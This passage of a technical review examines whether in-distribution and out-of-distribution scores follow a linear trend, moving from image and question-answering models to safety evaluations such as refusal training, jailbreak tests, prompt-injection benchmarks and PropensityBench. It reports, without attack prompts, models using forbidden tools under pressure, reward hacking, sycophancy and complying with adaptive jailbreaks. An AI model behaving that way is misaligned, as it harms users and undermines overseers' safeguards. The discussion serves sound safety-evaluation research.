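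They suggest, informally, that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. After a mild shift, most useful features still work, and the scores rise together. A larger shift makes more features misleading, so the relation weakens or reverses. After an extreme shift, almost nothing a model learned still applies, and every model does badly. They count attacks designed to fool a model among the extreme shifts.

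Wrong labels can reverse the trend too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was misleadingly linked to the label. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. When many labels were wrong and the models trained long enough to memorise every wrong label, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. When the models did not fully memorise the noisy data, the correlation was weaker but still positive.

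To memorise a wrong label, a model must rely on irrelevant details of that example, which can change when the data distribution shifts. More data doesn't necessarily help, because it also brings more wrong labels. In a simple linear experiment, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy datasets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. Safety datasets also contain mistakes, such as harmful answers that a judge marked as safe. But the team set the noise probability for the satellite images at 0.5, which is surely far above the error rate of a usable safety dataset. On another dataset, a low level of noise left the correlation between the two accuracies positive.

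Other measures of performance may not follow ID accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested how well 56 image models could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. This ability improved with ID accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, and then declined. Monitors are measured by recall at a fixed false positive rate, which also differs from accuracy, so there is reason to check the relation again for them.

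### Does a good line mean a bad test?

A strong linear trend could also mean that the OOD test doesn't penalize reliance on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that spurious features are never misleading in many popular OOD tests, so a model that uses every shortcut in its training data does well on both the in-distribution and OOD tests. They derive the conditions under which a shift does expose this reliance, and show that the linear trend disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still show the trend.

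Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. Testing the model on X-rays from a new hospital would not reveal this if that hospital also X-rayed its patients after treatment. The model would still fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

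A single OOD test can also contain both kinds of case. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to say whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on images from another hospital system. Across all 71,433 OOD images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. The team then used an algorithm to search for images on which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, and found a subset of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60. They also found a reversed subset of 25,000 out of 52,823 online comments in a dataset for detecting toxic comments, a task close to the work of a safety monitor.

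An algorithm that searches for a reversed relation might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one set of models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the reversed subset varied a lot, and it was only 6% of the OOD images in a collection of photos, paintings and sketches. These results show that a good linear fit can mask large groups of failures, but not how often a deployed model will encounter them.

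Effective robustness is measured against a line fitted to ordinary models' scores, but a test where that line fits well may not contain the shortcuts that an intervention is supposed to remove. An intervention with a ρ of zero on such a test could still be valuable elsewhere. Where there is no line, as on Camelyon17, ordinary models' OOD scores vary so much that a high score may be luck. Researchers can at least plot each type of OOD prompt separately before pooling them, and report the raw OOD scores wherever the fit is poor.

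### What to expect from safety tests

None of these results comes from measuring refusals, so applying them to safety tests is only a prediction. The pattern is most likely to hold for natural rewordings, such as a change of tense, that nobody designed with a particular model in mind. If a set of models differ mainly in how much refusal training they have had, their safe rates on plain and reworded requests may well fall along a line.

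Some natural-looking rewordings are not neutral tests, because researchers tend to publish those that current models get wrong, much as ImageNet-A collects photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models are also pretrained on different amounts of each language, so a baseline for language shifts should preferably use versions of a single pretrained model.

Scores on familiar and unfamiliar data could rise together even if models rely on shortcuts, and the shortcuts could go unnoticed. A model that has learned to refuse whenever it sees an alarming word would do well on direct harmful requests and on any rewording that keeps the word. It would fail when a request described a weapon without naming it, and it would also refuse a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

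The theory gives least reason to expect scores to fall on a line when attacks are fitted to a model. An attacker who keeps changing a prompt until the model complies is adapting the shift to that model, so the model's safe rate on plain requests may predict little about the outcome. Resistance to such attacks may also be a poor guide to performance under natural shifts. When Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier on their rebuilt test set, its scores lay almost exactly on the line formed by ordinary classifiers.

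Many safety tests use a fixed list of attack prompts that were found by attacking one model, then try the same list on others. In terms of the theorem, Δ is fitted to the first model and only partly to those that resemble it. The first model will probably fall well below the line, and similar models may too, even if a fresh attack on each model would succeed equally often.

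## What lifted image and text models above the trend

Some training methods might lift a model above the line that ordinary models follow. Taori and colleagues looked for such methods by testing 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Of the classifiers, 86 had a feature meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training, training on altered copies of images, or a modified network design.

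Some of the tests were synthetic. They altered existing images, for example by adding noise or fog, or by making small pixel changes chosen to fool the classifier. Others were natural, with unaltered images from a different source, such as ImageNetV2 or video frames. Many interventions worked on the synthetic tests, but most gave little or no effective robustness on the natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions such as noise, and −0.05 with effective robustness to pixel attacks. Even among the synthetic tests, training on one corruption seldom helped with another.

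The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped some models and not others.

| Model | Extra training data | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photos in 11,000 categories | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt (several versions) | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images held by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

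These gains are small for so much data. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy fell by 7.5 points between the two tests, compared with the 8.6 points the baseline predicted. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so chance can move a single model's score by almost a point, and the smallest gain in the table is close to the smallest the test can detect. As in the CIFAR-10 experiments, more data from the same source added no effective robustness. Adding more ImageNet categories didn't either.

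Results also depended heavily on the shift. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained model had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7, passing both tests for a useful intervention. But models of the same family were within 0.6 points of the line on ImageNetV2. A safety intervention that beats the baseline on one kind of unfamiliar prompt could likewise do nothing for another.

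### Adversarial training and video frames

Adversarial training is the intervention in this testbed with the closest parallel in safety work. For images, it means training on pictures with small pixel changes chosen to make the classifier fail. Its clearest benefit on unaltered images came in two tests built from videos. Each test takes one frame from a clip and up to 20 nearby frames that look almost the same to a person. The ID score is accuracy on the single frames. The OOD score is the share of groups in which the classifier labels every frame correctly.

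Across all the adversarially trained models, ρ averaged +6.7 points on the first video test and +4.9 on the second. Taori and colleagues reported an average τ only for versions of ResNet-50. For these, ρ averaged +4.3 and +3.9, while τ averaged −8.5 and −0.7.

A positive ρ can go with a negative τ here because adversarial training also lowered the ID score, and with it the prediction. If x is the ID score before the intervention and x′ the score after it, the definitions of ρ and τ give

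τ(f′) = ρ(f′) − ρ(f) − [β(x) − β(x′)]

The term in square brackets is the fall in the expected OOD score. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the line, ρ(f) is zero, and the averages for the first video test imply that the expected score fell by 12.8 points. The models' actual score fell by 8.5 points, 4.3 less than expected. On the second test, the expected score fell by 4.6 points and the actual score fell by 0.7, a difference of 3.9. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also less accurate on ImageNet, scoring 62.4% compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one.

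A plausible explanation is that a classifier trained to ignore small pixel changes gives neighbouring frames the same label more often, but also mislabels them more often. Adversarial training could similarly make language models behave more consistently across variants of a prompt but worse on ordinary prompts. This tradeoff isn't inevitable, though. EfficientNet-L2, which was trained partly on images labelled by another model, had a ρ of 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two video tests and still had high accuracy.

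### Why CLIP was more robust

The CLIP models were the first with large effective robustness on many natural shifts. OpenAI trained the original ones to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. They can classify photographs "zero-shot", without any training on ImageNet, by comparing each photograph with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and choosing the closest match. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while these models lose about 6.

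CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the amount of data, the source of the data, language in training, captions at test time, and the training objective, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Earlier experiments with random subsets of a dataset had ruled out the amount of data.

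To isolate the effect of language, researchers needed images with both captions and category labels. They found the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr, then trained one set of models on these captions and another on the labels, using the same images. On most of the natural shifts, both sets followed the same trend line, far below OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

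The team also tried more than a hundred ways of wording the captions at test time. Some raised ρ, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect, because random guessing scores equally badly on both tests and so narrows the gap between them. Other methods with a similar training objective gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet.

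The last experiment did the reverse, keeping the web images and removing most of the language. The team took a network trained on 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captioned set. Its effective robustness was also similar to the CLIP model's.

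Fang and colleagues conclude that the source of the training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. The evidence is strong, but the models they trained on ImageNet photographs with the original text reached at most about 32% accuracy, so that comparison covers only the low end of the trend line. They credit the greater diversity of web images in particular, which is likely right, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity on its own. For safety training, the result suggests collecting harmful requests from more varied sources before collecting more from the same one. Experiments on monitors can test this.

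### Which shifts pretraining helps with

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 55 models that were pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some had substantial effective robustness on a test set of sketches, but none had more than 1.8 points of it on ImageNetV2. The largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion captioned images, so a lack of scale probably doesn't explain the low ImageNetV2 results.

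They propose that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases in that data. Their argument starts with logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each input number. Suppose that every fine-tuning example lies in a subspace W of the possible inputs. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, then ends at

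final weights = w\* + (the part of the initial weights at right angles to W)

where w\* depends only on the fine-tuning data. If the third input number is zero in every example, for instance, its weight stays wherever pretraining left it. That weight may be very useful when the third number stops being zero. But fine-tuning fully determines how the model treats inputs inside W, so a better starting point can't remove a shortcut that the fine-tuning data rewards.

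The team checked this on altered versions of ImageNet. In one, each image had a colour tint that matched its category in the training data but not in the test data. In another, only the category frequencies changed between training and test. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness on either. They had a lot when the test images were upside down or had a tint that never appeared in training.

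If the same rule holds for refusals, pretraining should help with a language missing from the safety data, but it shouldn't help much with a shortcut that the data rewards, such as refusing whenever an alarming word appears. Correcting the data may take few examples. For a hair-colour task, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 64 photographs, chosen from the much larger CelebA face dataset to remove a bias. That model was more robust than one fine-tuned on the full dataset.

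### How fine-tuning erodes robustness

Safety training usually starts from a pretrained model, so it could damage robustness that the model already has. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness (ρ) after every pass through the fine-tuning data in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. In pretrained image models, ρ rose until partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions. Models that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

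Over the same period, both ID and OOD accuracy went up. The published fit for ImageNetV2 shows how this is possible:

logit(OOD) = 0.9225 × logit(ID) − 0.4896

The trend for models with no pretraining predicts an OOD accuracy of 47.1% at an ID accuracy of 60%, and 68.8% at 80%. Suppose a pretrained model improves from 60% ID and 52% OOD to 80% ID and 68.8% OOD. It gains almost 17 points on unfamiliar images, but its ρ, the difference between its OOD accuracy and the trend's prediction, falls from about 5 points to zero. Stopping its training early to preserve ρ would leave it less accurate. The fall in ρ means the model no longer has an advantage over a model with no pretraining that reaches the same ID score.

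The robust models also made different mistakes from ordinary classifiers. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every ordinary classifier in the comparison, but the best model, at its peak effective robustness, got a tenth of these right. This conflicts with the simple account of the linear trend, which assumes that the same images are hard for all models. By the end of fine-tuning, the model's errors looked much more like those of ordinary classifiers.

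Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning, and none worked. Mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data helped the network keep 63% accuracy on the pretraining task instead of 39%, but its effective robustness was no higher. Harder fine-tuning examples raised peak effective robustness, but a model trained only on those examples never became as accurate.

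Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed one mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer. Full fine-tuning had higher average in-distribution accuracy (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower out-of-distribution accuracy (59.3% against 66.2%).

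A made-up example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows how this can happen. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already produced a perfect feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. A new final layer multiplies the feature by v, which starts at 0. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

- **Linear probing** changes only v, which rises to 1. The model is then right on all inputs.
- **Full fine-tuning** changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, they end at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Updates to b₂ are proportional to x₂, so b₂ stays at 1.

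The fully fine-tuned model makes no errors on the training data. But when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because the final layer has adapted to a feature that changed in only one direction. If v had started at 1, there would have been no error to correct and b₁ would not have changed. This suggests linear probing first and then fully fine-tuning, which gave the best averages, 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% out-of-distribution.

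In a real network, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images further than those of unfamiliar ones, but only by about 13%. Distortion can't be the whole explanation, because Andreassen and colleagues saw effective robustness disappear on ImageNetV2 even when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged. The size of the distribution shift probably matters too. Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD tests that Kumar and colleagues used, and the two exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test sets that most resemble the originals.

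Later results are mixed. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting image models and found the opposite ranking, with an average OOD robustness of 61% for linear probing and 73% for full fine-tuning. Crabbé and colleagues found that CLIP models lost some effective robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet but usually kept a significant amount. The fine-tuning dataset may explain part of the difference. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang and Cheung (2024) fine-tuned models on small datasets and found that the CLIP models with the most pretraining data lost the most robustness and ended up less robust than models with less pretraining. Conventionally trained classifiers did not show this pattern. Fine-tuning on a small refusal dataset could therefore harm a heavily pretrained model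 more than its ID score shows, but results from image models alone are not enough to infer this.

### Averaging the weights

A surprisingly simple method recovers much of the loss. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the two versions, weight by weight:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ is the weights before fine-tuning, θ₁ is the weights after it, and α sets the mixture. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on five shifted tests when α is 0.5.

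| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Last layer fine-tuned, then averaged | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Whole network fine-tuned, then averaged | 86.8% | 76.9% |

When the team fine-tuned the whole network, averaging raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 8.3 points and in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6. Nearly all of the out-of-distribution gain is therefore effective robustness. The averaged model was also more accurate than either of the two models it combines, both in and out of distribution.

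Averaging works here because the second network was fine-tuned from the first, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between their weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a network that is no better than chance. When only the last layer is fine-tuned, averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. In that case, the original model was more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow whichever model was better on those images. Wortsman and colleagues do not establish exactly why the method works for whole networks.

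They also found that changing the settings of ordinary fine-tuning can greatly change OOD accuracy while barely changing ID accuracy. Two learning rates, which control the size of each training step, gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart. Two refusal-trained models with the same ID safe rate might differ just as much in their OOD safe rates, in which case a developer couldn't tell from the ID rate which model was safer OOD.

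Averaging may work less well for safety training. The original CLIP model was already good at its task, whereas a language model often answers harmful requests before safety training, and averaging could bring some of that behaviour back. But averaging also helped on satellite images and wildlife photographs, where the original model scored below 30%. It improved OOD performance by 3.5 and 6.2 points over fine-tuning alone.

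Researchers have since applied the method to language models to improve their reasoning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late versions of a model from its fine-tuning on worked solutions, to combine the variety of the early version's answers with the accuracy of the late version's. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the averaged model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model. These gains in reasoning were measured without a baseline fit, so they don't establish that averaging gives language models effective robustness.

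### Question answering

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) did for text much of what the ImageNet testbed had done for images. They tested more than 350 language models on 16 question-answering datasets. The ID test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the other 15 datasets drew on sources such as news, film plots, Amazon reviews and medical papers. They scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

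The models the team fine-tuned on all of SQuAD followed a common trend on logit axes, whatever their architecture. Model size made little difference to effective robustness, and neither did methods that update only a small share of the weights, although one might expect these to preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. RXF and FreeLB, two methods that borrow from adversarial training and were designed to improve generalisation, also gave no noticeable effective robustness.

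Models not fine-tuned on SQuAD were well above the trend, whether they answered zero-shot or were given a few solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning). The best in-context model did about as well on the other datasets as the best fine-tuned model, despite scoring more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. Fine-tuning on a few examples gave results in between, provided the model still answered by generating text, as in pretraining. For GPT-type models, going from 16 to 1,024 examples raised the SQuAD score and lowered effective robustness, much as longer fine-tuning does in image models.

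The advantage mostly disappeared on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with passages from web searches, where only the largest zero-shot and in-context models had extra robustness. Part of the overall advantage may come from using SQuAD as the ID test, because it is more familiar to the models fine-tuned on it. Awadalla and colleagues did not use a second ID test, the kind of check that removed most of CLIP's apparent advantage over models trained on ImageNet.

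Comparing a refusal-trained model with one that only has safety instructions in its prompt would have the same problem if the in-distribution test came from the refusal dataset.

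## Whether safety scores follow a trend at all

Measuring effective robustness requires a baseline trend between the ID and OOD safety scores of ordinary models. The closest evidence on whether such a trend exists comes from studies that put many released models through many safety tests and check whether the tests rank the models similarly. Most of these studies report rank correlations, which are 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. A value near 0 means that one score is little help in predicting the other for those models, while a high value doesn't prove that the scores lie on a line.

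### Weak agreement across many tests

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment tests that cover deception, compliance with harmful requests, factual accuracy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). The mean rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107. When the team shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, 95% of the shuffles gave a mean between −0.019 and 0.029. The observed correlation is therefore larger than chance would likely produce, but it is weak. If two tests correlate at 0.107, one ranking accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other (0.107²).

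Results varied widely around the average. Two tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) agreed strongly, as did two tests of whether a model admits that it lacks information, but two tests of reward hacking did not.

The team also looked for the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models, called the first principal component. It explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data. They then left out one test at a time, built the combination from the others, and used it to predict how the models would rank on the missing test. The predicted and actual rankings had a mean correlation of 0.288, so a model's results on 32 alignment tests only weakly predicted its result on the 33rd.

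Tests of knowledge and reasoning agree with each other far more. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a mean correlation of 0.675 between such tests, and a first principal component that explained 71% of the variance. Some of this contrast comes from the choice of models. Their 26 chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, whereas OpenAI's 13 are fairly recent products of one company. When models have similar scores, random error affects their ranking more.

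*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability ranked models consistently, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. Many safety concepts may have several dimensions, so the paper does not attribute the inconsistency to poor test design.

These results make a single trend across all alignment tests very unlikely. They are less informative about mild shifts, such as a change of tense, because the tests differ in topic, format and grading all at once. The ImageNet equivalent would be comparing accuracy on animal photographs with accuracy on medical scans, where nobody would expect a linear trend.

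### Tests of AI agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a command line. Kendall's W, which measures how well the benchmarks' rankings of the models agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.10. Unrelated rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time.

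*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger audit with scores for the same 18 models on three benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent tests whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools. In R-Judge, the model labels records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The table shows scores for five of the 18 models, where 1 is the safest score. The R-Judge column is the share of safe records that the model labelled safe.

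| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last on R-Judge. The choice of test items probably doesn't explain such reversals, since the models ranked almost identically on two random halves of the same benchmark.

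Scoring rules explain some of it. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours weak agents. On InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B produced valid output in 116 of 300 cases, and its score covers only those. The score would be 0.12 if all the invalid outputs counted as successful attacks, and 0.74 if they all counted as safe.

R-Judge's official metric, F1, has a different flaw. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). For R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model's F1 is 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with valid results. A trend fitted to F1 could therefore reward models for labeling safe records "unsafe", much as a safe rate rewards a model that refuses everything.

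The audit also shows that small samples can mislead. With seven models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising safe behaviour, but with 18 models it was +0.02. When two rankings of n models are unrelated, their correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out one developer's models could still change the 18-model correlation to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

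### Closer agreement within one kind of harm

Wang, Han and colleagues also compared AgentHarm with a jailbreak test, which wraps harmful requests in prompts designed to get around refusals. After removing the part of each ranking that two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, could predict, they found a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models. Both safety tests measure willingness to help with harm, AgentHarm through actions and the jailbreak test through written answers. General reluctance to answer probably doesn't explain the correlation, because AgentHarm scores were almost unrelated to how often models refused harmless requests on XSTest (−0.01, across 17 models).

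The correlation of 0.72 is the best sign of a trend in the audit, but it is far from a usable baseline. It leaves about half the variation unexplained, and its 95% interval, which accounts for the choice of developers, runs from +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would have been +0.46, with an interval that includes zero.

When the jailbreak score was based on only one jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the score couldn't distinguish between them, and its correlation with AgentHarm was +0.50. Averaging over three jailbreak prompts solved this.

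A larger study supports the idea that different kinds of harm follow separate trends. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives each of 134 models an ability score on each of eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory separates a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions, much as Recht and colleagues did in their sketch of the linear trend. If one underlying ability governed all eight benchmarks, it should explain most of the variance between models. A single ability explained only 47% of it, while three abilities explained 77%.

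HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, fell under one of these abilities. TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell under a second with Do-Not-Answer, and this ability was almost unrelated to the first (correlation 0.01). The groups don't neatly match the types of harm tested, though. AdvBench also consists of harmful requests, but it fell under a third ability with a health benchmark. That ability had a correlation of 0.65 with the first.

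In the first group, OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, sat at the opposite end of the same scale, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A clear linear trend between two refusal tests could therefore mostly reflect how readily each model refuses any request. The audit's small XSTest comparison found no link between refusing harmful and harmless requests, so this needs checking for each new baseline.

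### Two shifts in one benchmark

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct check because it changes one feature of its scenarios at a time. In each scenario, an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent then receives increasingly urgent messages to finish, which cite, for example, a deadline or a financial loss. A model's safe rate is the share of scenarios in which it never uses the forbidden tool. The team ran 12 models with an alarming name for the forbidden tool and again with a harmless-sounding one, keeping the warnings about its consequences the same.

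Four of the models had nearly the same safe rate before any pressure:

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.4% | 87.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.3% | 22.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 53.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.1% | 77.1% | 51.5% |

Sehwag and colleagues don't fit a trend line, but one can be fitted to their published scores. For the change of name, the rank correlation across the 12 models is 0.93, and a straight line on logit axes has a slope of 0.52 and an R² of 0.84. That fit is about as good as the one for video frames, the loosest ImageNet fit mentioned earlier. OpenAI's o4-mini still falls about 12 points below the line and o3-mini about 9 points above it, so a new training method would need a large ρ to stand out.

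Between the no-pressure and full-pressure scores, the rank correlation drops to 0.64 and R² to 0.47. Much of the drop comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scores about 52 points below the line. Without it, the rank correlation would be 0.87. However, the full-pressure score counts failures at every level, including those before any pressure, so some of the agreement comes from counting the same failures in both scores.

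Twelve models are too few to settle anything, and neither condition is known to match any model's training data. Still, the pattern is what the image results suggest. Scores follow a line fairly well when the wording changes, but when the situation changes more, a single unusual model can ruin the fit.

### Safer than capability predicts

*Safetywashing* examines whether safety scores measure anything beyond general capability, a question related to effective robustness but distinct from it. Ren and colleagues standardised their 26 models' results on 12 capability benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. The table shows some of the results.

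| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with altered text | +0.66 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

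*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* concludes that scores on around half of safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability. A developer could raise these scores just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. It recommends that developers of new safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability.

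Later correlations for harmful behaviour vary, but most are weak. In the audit by Wang, Han and colleagues, the correlation between knowledge scores and safety under jailbreaks was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41, including newer ones. The correlation between knowledge scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety under pressure and a popular rating of chat quality. These figures are not good evidence of a historical trend, because the studies used different models and attacks.

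Being safer than capability predicts is different from being safer than the ID safety score predicts. On the invented baseline used earlier, an ordinary model with an ID safe rate of 80% has an OOD rate of 52.7%, and one at 90% has 68.1%. Suppose refusal training raises a model's ID rate from 80% to 90% and its OOD rate from 52.7% to 68.1% without changing its knowledge. The model is now safer than its capability predicts, but ρ is still zero because the model is still on the baseline. A larger model might have an ID rate of 80% and an OOD rate of 60% because it is better at recognising disguised requests. Its ρ is about +7 points, but its greater capability may explain the whole gain.

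A study could account for both by putting them in the same baseline:

β(x, c) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · c + b)

Here c is the model's capability score. As with two ID tests, the comparison models' ID safe rates and capability scores must vary separately.

Jagadeesh and colleagues made a similar adjustment for capability in their OpenAI analysis, using tests of science, mathematics and programming. It lowered the mean correlation between alignment tests from 0.107 to 0.063, and the mean correlation for predicting a left-out test from 0.288 to 0.165. Both were still above the range for shuffled data. Capability therefore explains some of the weak correlation between these tests, but apparently not all of it.

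### Building a baseline for safety

A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that fits a line from ID to OOD safety scores and measures interventions against it. The correlations above come mostly from unrelated commercial models, which are a poor basis for such a line because their developers use different data, refusal rules and training methods. When Wang, Han and colleagues compared models after adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for about 57% of the variation in jailbreak safety and 34% in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. A new method measured against such a mixture could appear robust just because its developer's models usually are.

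A better design starts from one base model and varies the amount of ordinary safety training. A team could fine-tune separate copies on random subsets of one refusal dataset, then score each copy on held-out requests from that dataset and on one type of OOD prompt. Many of the subsets must be small, because the nearly 3,000 English examples in the Slovenian experiment almost eliminated harmful answers in English, and runs of that size would all score near 100%. Subsets of perhaps 20 to 500 examples would spread the scores out more. Each size needs several runs with different random seeds to show how far ordinary models fall from the trend line.

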